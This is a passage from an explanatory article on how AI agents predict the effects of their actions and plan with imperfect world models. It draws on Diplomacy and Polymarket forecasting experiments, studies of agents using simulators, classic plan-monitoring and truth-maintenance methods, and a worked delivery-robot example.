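| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| Simple comparison | 51.1% | 7.7% | 68.8% | 61.4% |

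The simple baseline for Diplomacy assumes that every known order succeeds and all other pieces stay where they are. For Polymarket, the baseline is a conventional statistical model trained on 687,000 examples.

Scoring whole boards is strict, since one misplaced army makes the prediction wrong. When pieces are scored individually, Qwen3-8B falls only from 97.7 with all players' orders to 84.3 with only its own. But copying the current board unchanged scores 81.5, so the model improves little on that when given only its own orders. In the phases when armies move and fight, Qwen3-8B predicts 30.8% of boards exactly with all orders and 1.8% with only its own. Assuming that everyone else stands still gives 1.9%.

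More training examples mainly taught the models how the world works. Increasing the number from 5,000 to 320,000 raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 48.9% to 88.4% when it was given all players' orders, but only from 16.2% to 25.4% when it was given just its own. Asking Qwen3-8B to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board raised its score from 20.8% to 22.9%. In a separate test on games where players negotiate, giving a fine-tuned model the messages the agent sent and received made no difference.

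Even good predictions of individual players rarely produce a correct prediction of the whole board. DipNet, a program that learned to imitate human players from far more games, predicted 46% of the other players' orders correctly. But when the researchers used its predictions to work out the next board, they got it right in only 0.1% of movement phases. Errors compound across players much as they do across steps. If each of ten independent guesses has a 46% chance of being right, all ten are right about 0.04% of the time.

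The gap was smaller in Polymarket, where the agent's own large order may drive the price. Giving Qwen3-1.7B the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by about one percentage point when the agent placed a large order, and by about 22 points when the agent did nothing.

### Five steps of Diplomacy and a day of trading

Ni and colleagues then had the models predict five Diplomacy phases in a row, using each predicted board as the input to the next prediction. Given every player's orders, Qwen3-8B predicted the fifth board exactly in 13.2% of rollouts. This is close to the 12% expected if each step had an independent 65.1% chance of being right. Given only the agent's own orders, no model predicted any of its 500 fifth boards exactly.

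They also measured how much of the error came from chaining predictions. Given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B's fifth prediction scored 86.5 on the measure that scores pieces individually when it started from the real fourth board, and 55.4 when it started from the predicted one. Given everyone's orders, it scored 97.9 and 94.1.

In Polymarket, the fine-tuned models did slightly better when they predicted the price 24 hours ahead directly than when they chained 24 hourly predictions (a rollout), even though the rollout received updates on real trading activity. When given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B was right 59.0% of the time directly and 57.0% by rollout. Skipping the intermediate steps can therefore help avoid compounding error, but it didn't help every model. When GPT-6-Luna was given all the orders, it directly predicted an unchanged price in 45.4% of cases, but the price was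 actually unchanged in 3.6%. Its rollouts were more accurate. Neither method had a smaller average price error than a forecast of no change.

### Orders nobody gave

An agent also needs predictions for actions that aren't in any log. In Diplomacy, the researchers could check these predictions by changing one player's orders, keeping everyone else's the same, and computing the result with the game's rules engine. They then compared the actual difference between the two resulting boards with the difference the model predicted.

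Sometimes the new orders made no difference to the next board. When Qwen3-8B was given only the agent's own orders, it still predicted a change in 59.6% of these cases. When it was given everyone's orders, it did so in 29.4%. According to the researchers, the model has to guess the other players' orders, and may guess different ones for each of the agent's options. If so, it treats a change in its own guess as an effect of the agent's action. The players write their orders in secret, so the agent's choice can't affect the others' orders in the same phase. A fair comparison would therefore use the same guesses for both options.

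The GPT-6 models got worse when they had everyone's orders. GPT-6-Sol's rate of false changes rose from 40.4% to 83.3%. Randomness in its answers may explain part of this increase. The model predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of 17 groups of identical requests.

### Plans that work only inside the model

To see how these errors affect decisions, Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten phases of Diplomacy from 500 starting positions. It succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. DipNet chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. In the real engine, the agent succeeded 65.0% of the time. Ni and colleagues then had it play with each language model simulating the game, recorded its orders, and replayed them in the engine against opponents who responded to the real board.

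| World model | All orders known: success inside the model | All orders known: replayed | Own orders only: success inside the model | Own orders only: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8% | 50.8% | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 41.0% | 41.4% | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 18.2% | 34.2% | 61.0% | 38.0% |

Given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B made the plans look about twice as successful as they were. The optimizer's curse can't explain this, because the agent didn't use the language model to choose between plans. DipNet responded to whatever board the model produced. The model must have predicted games that were too easy for the agent, and correcting for selection would not remove that bias. GPT-6-Luna's success was low with all orders known because it often produced boards that broke the rules, which counted as failures.

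In each movement phase, the agent considered several sets of orders and carried out the one whose predicted board looked best. When the predictions used every player's orders, results improved with more candidates, and with ten candidates a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples did almost as well as the engine. When the predictions used only the agent's orders, the same model gave almost no benefit. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the gain it predicted for the chosen orders kept growing but the actual gain did not, which is the pattern expected from the optimizer's curse.

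Ni and colleagues conclude that an agent should plan for a range of things the others might do, instead of relying on one prediction. The opponents in their study always followed the same policy, so the results may not carry over to games against people or against opponents who learn.

### Learning from games that never happened

The same flawed predictions were still useful for training. The researchers trained a new Qwen3-1.7B player to copy the agent's orders from successful games, some played in the engine and some imagined by the world model with only the agent's orders. They tested each version from 200 starting positions:

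| Training | Success in the real engine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real games | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined games | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real games | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined games | 47.5% |
| 1,000 real games, starting from the world model trained on 320,000 examples | 59.5% |

Adding 1,000 imagined games helped nearly as much as adding 1,000 real ones. With only 200 test games, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but the players' average gains in supply centres showed a similar pattern. The imagined games probably helped this much because DipNet also chose the agent's orders in them, so the new player was copying a competent player's response to each board. The boards only had to be plausible, even if the real opponents would never have produced them.

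### Whether predictions respond to actions

Besides compounding error, Chu and colleagues list four failures that recur across world models:

- **Confusing similar states.** A model may treat two nearly identical web pages as the same, and the agent may then do something irreversible on the wrong one. They recommend explicit checks at key points and a better memory of earlier observations.
- **Ignoring the action.** If a model predicts much the same future whatever the agent does, its predictions can't help the agent choose. The remedy is to test directly whether changing the action changes the prediction.
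- **Loopholes.** A planner that searches widely will find plans that succeed only because of a flaw in the model. Hard constraints on what the model may predict would close some of these.
- **Misplaced confidence after a change.** A new version of an app, for example, can make a model confidently wrong. They suggest watching for such changes and treating confident mistakes as a reason to revise the model.

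To detect the second failure, they propose a measure called counterfactual outcome deviation. It takes two action sequences that differ only at step k, and calculates the expected distance d between the final states that the model predicts for them:

COD(k) = E[d(final state 1, final state 2)]

A value near zero means that the model hardly responds to the action. Such a model can still predict well. When Ni and colleagues reversed the agent's orders in 1,000 Polymarket examples, the fine-tuned models' predictions moved in the expected direction only about 52% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-6-Sol and 94% for GPT-6-Luna. Yet the fine-tuned models better predicted how prices actually moved. The expected direction came from average price movements in past trades, so this test doesn't show what any particular order would have caused.

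A high responsiveness score is not necessarily good either. In the Diplomacy test with changed orders, GPT-6-Luna predicted 9.5 changes to the board on average when it knew everyone's orders, but the true average was 3.9. This overreaction would give it a high responsiveness score. To detect it, we have to compare the predicted difference with the real one. We can do this in Diplomacy because the engine can replay the same position with different orders, but not for Polymarket, which has no such engine.

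## Looking before acting, and checking the prediction afterwards

Once the delivery robot has a prediction for each route, it can still simulate the routes in more detail or find out more about the door before setting off. Either takes time, so the robot needs a way to tell whether the delay is worth it.

### What a look at the door is worth

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the door is unlocked. The short route then takes 7.2 minutes on average and the long one 7, so without looking it should take the long route. If it could check the door before choosing, it would take the short route when the door was unlocked and the long one when it was locked:

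(0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 7) = 5.2 minutes

The saving, 7 − 5.2 = 1.8 minutes, is the value of perfect information. In the university lecture *Value of Information*, Gross compares a source of perfect information to a clairvoyant whose forecasts always come true. The robot should spend at most 1.8 minutes getting such a forecast. If it can check a camera in 30 seconds, it saves 1.3 minutes on average. If it would have to call the caretaker for 2 minutes, it should take the long route without calling.

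The value of looking depends on how sure the robot already is:

| Probability the door is unlocked | Best average without looking | Average after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.0 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 0.60 | 7.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 0.625 | 7.0 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 0.90 | 4.8 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

Looking is most valuable at 0.625, where the two routes are equally good. An hour after seeing the door unlocked, the robot has little reason to check again, but after five hours it has good reason to.

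Real sources of information make mistakes, which lowers their value. If the camera is right 80% of the time, whether or not the door is locked, its value falls to about 1 minute. If it is right only 52% of the time, it has no value, because the robot should take the long route whatever the camera shows, so looking cannot change its choice.

The same reasoning applies to further simulation, except that a simulation only works out the consequences of what the robot already believes. However many times the robot simulates the short route, it won't discover whether the door is locked. But if it has a copy of the cleaning timetable and hasn't yet worked out whether the cleaners will block the long route at two o'clock, a simulation could change its choice. The robot can estimate how much time each check would save on average, and act when no check would save more time than it takes. These estimates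 are also predictions, so they can be wrong.

### Agents with an exact simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use a simulator well when its predictions are correct. They gave nine vision-language models, which take images and text, four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the task environment, so a model could try an action there and see the result without affecting the real task.

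Each model worked under three conditions. It either didn't know about the simulator, could use it when it liked, or had instructions to simulate every action before taking it. The table shows how often each model used the optional simulator at least once in a task, and its success rate under each condition:

| Model | Used the optional simulator | Success without it | Success with it optional | Success with it required |
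|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

When the simulator was optional, six models did worse by 4 to 8 percentage points, and the two that improved gained 1 or 2. The researchers ran each task once per condition, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, but it used the simulator in only 20% of those tasks.

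All nine models did worse when they had to simulate. The limit of 15 turns per task may be part of the reason. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, simulating an action uses up a turn, just as taking it does. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations and 14.4 turns per task, which would have left it about two turns to act.

But the models also misused the predictions, at a rate that Qian and colleagues put at about 15%. In these tasks, the models often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. GPT-4o sorted most of the failures by cause, and it agreed with the researchers on the main cause in 82% of 60 cases. Models that called the simulator more often tended to fail more often, though this could be partly because they called it more on hard tasks.

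The researchers also gave the models questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy hardly changed for any model. The generator sometimes produced faulty images, so this part of the study doesn't test what agents do with exact predictions.

Qian and colleagues observed that agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make the agent more confident in it. They suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. An agent that simulates only one action may not know whether another would be better, even if the simulation is accurate.

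The study left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. Stronger models released since then may use a simulator better, but the results show that accurate predictions alone don't guarantee better choices.

### Checking a plan while it runs

Once the robot sets off, it can compare its predictions with what happens. To do this efficiently, it has to identify which facts the rest of its plan depends on. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX, a program that supervised a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Another program, STRIPS, made the plans and described each action by its preconditions, the statements the action would add to the robot's model of the world, and the statements it would delete.

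PLANEX works backwards from the goal. The conditions that must hold before an action are the action's own preconditions, plus anything that later steps need and this action won't provide. Suppose the delivery robot plans to go to the door, drive through it into an office, and put down the parcel:

| Point in the plan | Conditions that must hold |
|---|---|
| Before going to the door | The robot is in the corridor, the door is unlocked, and the parcel is on the tray |
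| Before driving through | The robot is at the door, the door is unlocked, and the parcel is on the tray |
| Before putting down the parcel | The robot is in the office and the parcel is on the tray |
| At the end | The parcel is in the office |

The robot can reach the door even if it is locked, but "the door is unlocked" is a condition of the plan from the start because the robot will need it later. If the caretaker reports that the door is locked, the robot can change its plan before it leaves. It can ignore the corridor light, which isn't a condition anywhere in the plan.

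Before each action, PLANEX searches the table from the bottom up for a row whose conditions all hold. If that is the bottom row, the job is done. Otherwise PLANEX takes the action that follows the row. It can therefore repeat an action that failed, or stop early if someone has already carried the parcel into the office. If no row holds, STRIPS searches for a new plan that will make one of them hold, and the robot then continues with the old plan.

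In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored these conditions in a triangle table. Each action has a column listing the facts it adds and which of them remain true after each later action. An extra column on the left holds the facts the plan needs from the starting situation. The conditions for each point in the plan form a rectangle within the table, so PLANEX can test a fact once even if several steps rely on it. The 1972 version also replaced the names of particular rooms and doors with variables, so if the robot found the door between the second and third rooms locked, it could sometimes reuse the same general plan to go through a fourth room instead.

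However, PLANEX tests conditions against the robot's model of the world, which may be wrong. Fikes described a hypothetical run in which a robot has to push three boxes together and its model wrongly lists a door as open. All the conditions hold in the model, so PLANEX sends the robot to the door. The robot finds the door closed and corrects its model. No row's conditions all hold any longer, so STRIPS plans a route through two other doors.

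The delivery robot would make the same mistake with its five-hour-old belief. It needs to check some of its conditions by observation, and can use the value of information to decide which checks are worth the time.

### Finding the belief at fault

When a prediction fails, the robot has to work out which belief was false. This is easy if it can see that the door is locked. Suppose instead that it took the short route and has only a log of where it was each minute, which shows that it was late.

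The robot can find possible causes if it has a record of what each prediction depended on. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces programs that keep such records to a 1978 thesis by Jon Doyle. He described a truth maintenance system (TMS), a separate module that maintains a problem-solving program's beliefs. In de Kleer's version (*An Assumption-based TMS*, 1986), each statement has a label that lists the smallest consistent sets of assumptions from which it follows. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is called a "nogood".

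Suppose the robot made three assumptions:

- **A:** the door is still unlocked.
- **B:** the corridor beyond the door is clear.
- **C:** the motor is running at normal speed.

Its statements and their labels are:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The door is unlocked | {A} |
| The robot gets through the door within 3 minutes | {A, C} |
| The trip takes 4 minutes | {A, B, C} |
| The long route would take 7 minutes | {C} |

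According to the log, the robot still hadn't got through the door after 3 minutes. This contradicts a statement that follows from A and C, so {A, C} is a nogood and at least one of the two is false. The system removes every set containing both A and C from the labels. That leaves no support for the 4-minute prediction, so the robot drops it. It can keep its prediction for the long route, which depends only on C, and it has no reason to doubt B.

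Doyle's system kept only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so the robot would have to give up A or C immediately. With de Kleer's system, the robot can reason from {A, B} and {B, C} separately until it knows more. It can also treat "I take the short route" and "I take the long route" as assumptions, which keeps its conclusions about the two routes separate, as hypothetical contexts do.

The robot can choose between A and C by considering which is more likely to be false. In an example from Boutilier and Becher (1995), wet grass is much more likely to be caused by a sprinkler than by a tanker truck exploding in front of the yard. After five hours, there is a 39% chance that someone has locked the robot's door. If the motor has a 1% chance of running slowly, independently of the door, the probability that the door is locked rises to about 98% once the robot knows that A or C is false.

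The robot could also make another observation. An earlier program by de Kleer looked for faults in electronic circuits by assuming that each component worked. The best next measurement was the one that gave the most information about the assumptions still in doubt. For the robot, that measurement could be its wheel speed. If the wheels are turning normally, C is true and A must be false.

But a truth maintenance system can trace a wrong prediction only to assumptions in its records. Suppose the robot has to open the door with its electronic key, and the card reader has lost power. If nobody listed the power supply as an assumption, the robot will still conclude that A or C is false. If it then checks its wheels and finds them working, it will be certain that someone locked the door, even if nobody did.

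### Correcting an agent's model

Someone who knows more than the agent can also correct it. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) uses the situation calculus to define what such a correction should contain. Belle's theory describes both what is true and what the agent believes. If a plan would work but the agent can't tell, the correction is the smallest change that lets it know.

Belle's examples involve picking up objects and dropping them, with the aim of breaking them:

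- **A missing action:** an agent drops an object without knowing that it is glass, so it doesn't know that the object has broken. It would know if it had tested the object for glass before dropping it.
- **A missing fact:** alternatively, a user can simply tell the agent that the object is glass.
- **A false belief:** another object becomes fragile if the agent quenches it, meaning cools it very rapidly, but this works only on metal. The object is metal, but the agent believes it isn't. It has to replace that belief before it can know that quenching and dropping the object will break it.

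Suppose the delivery robot believes that the door is locked when it is unlocked. The short route would take 4 minutes, but the robot can't derive this. Replacing "the door is locked" with "the door is unlocked" corrects the belief.

Belle assumes that the agent already has the right rules about what actions do, so his method corrects only the agent's beliefs about the starting situation. For example, it couldn't add a missing rule that opening the door sets off an alarm. The method also relies on someone who knows the truth.

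### Beliefs that the agent never tests

If nobody corrects the robot's belief that the door is locked, the robot will keep taking the long route. Monitoring detects no error, because each trip takes the predicted 7 minutes. If the door is always unlocked, the robot loses 3 minutes a day, or 5 hours over 100 days.

As in Sutton's mazes, the opposite mistake wouldn't last. If the robot wrongly believed the door was unlocked, it would take the short route and find the door locked. Agents tend to choose options they have overestimated, so they are more likely to discover and correct overestimates than underestimates.

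The robot could try the short route once to see. Suppose that the door is either always unlocked, with probability q, or always locked, and that the robot has N trips left. If the door is unlocked, trying it saves 3 minutes on each of the N trips. If it is locked, the robot loses 5 minutes once. A trial is worth making if:

3Nq > 5(1 − q)

| Trips left | Smallest probability that justifies a trial |
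|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

With many trips ahead, the robot should test even a route it thinks is almost certainly slow. If the door can change between locked and unlocked, the robot should require a higher probability that it is unlocked before testing it, because the benefit may not last. If the robot is certain that the door is locked, q is zero, and by this calculation a trial is never worthwhile, however many trips remain.

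The calculation is different if a trial could do permanent damage. With 100 trips left and q = 0.05, a trial saves about 10 minutes on average. Suppose the short route also passes an open stairwell, and losing the robot would be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of falling then means an average loss of 10 minutes, which cancels almost the whole benefit. The robot also couldn't use what it learned from the fall, and it has little basis for estimating the risk beforehand because it has never taken that route.

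A partial trial may be much safer. The robot could drive as far as the door, test the handle and come back. It would learn whether the door was unlocked without going near the stairwell.

### Learning about the route not taken

The robot can sometimes learn about one route from a trip by the other. Suppose both routes cross a lobby, and a crowd there adds 2 minutes to either. The robot takes the short route and arrives after 14 minutes. It can use Pearl's three steps to work out how long the long route would have taken:

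1. **Infer the background facts.** The short route takes 4 minutes if the door is unlocked and the lobby is clear, 6 if the door is unlocked and the lobby is crowded, 12 if the door is locked and the lobby is clear, and 14 if the door is locked and the lobby is crowded. The trip took 14 minutes, so the door was locked and the lobby was crowded.
2. **Change the action.** The robot supposes that it took the long route, and leaves the door and the crowd as they were.
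3. **Predict.** The long route takes 7 minutes, plus 2 for the crowd, so the trip would have taken 9 minutes.

The robot would have saved 5 minutes. If it had skipped the first step and used its usual figure of 7 minutes for the long route, it would have overestimated the saving by 2 minutes.

The agent can also look for a smaller change that would have led to a different outcome. Belle defines a counterfactual explanation of an outcome as a plan, as close as possible to the original, that the agent could have carried out and that would have led to the opposite outcome. One of his measures of closeness is the difference in the number of actions. If the robot had its electronic key with it, the closest plan might be the same trip with one extra action, unlocking the door. That trip would have taken 7 minutes, including 1 for the door and 2 for the crowd, which is quicker than the long route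 on that day.

The robot learned about the long route only because both routes cross the lobby. Its estimate of 7 minutes for the rest of that route comes from its existing beliefs, and nothing on the trip tested that estimate. If a lift on the long route had broken down that morning, the robot would still conclude that the long route would have taken 9 minutes. To find out about the lift, it would have to go that way or hear from someone who had.
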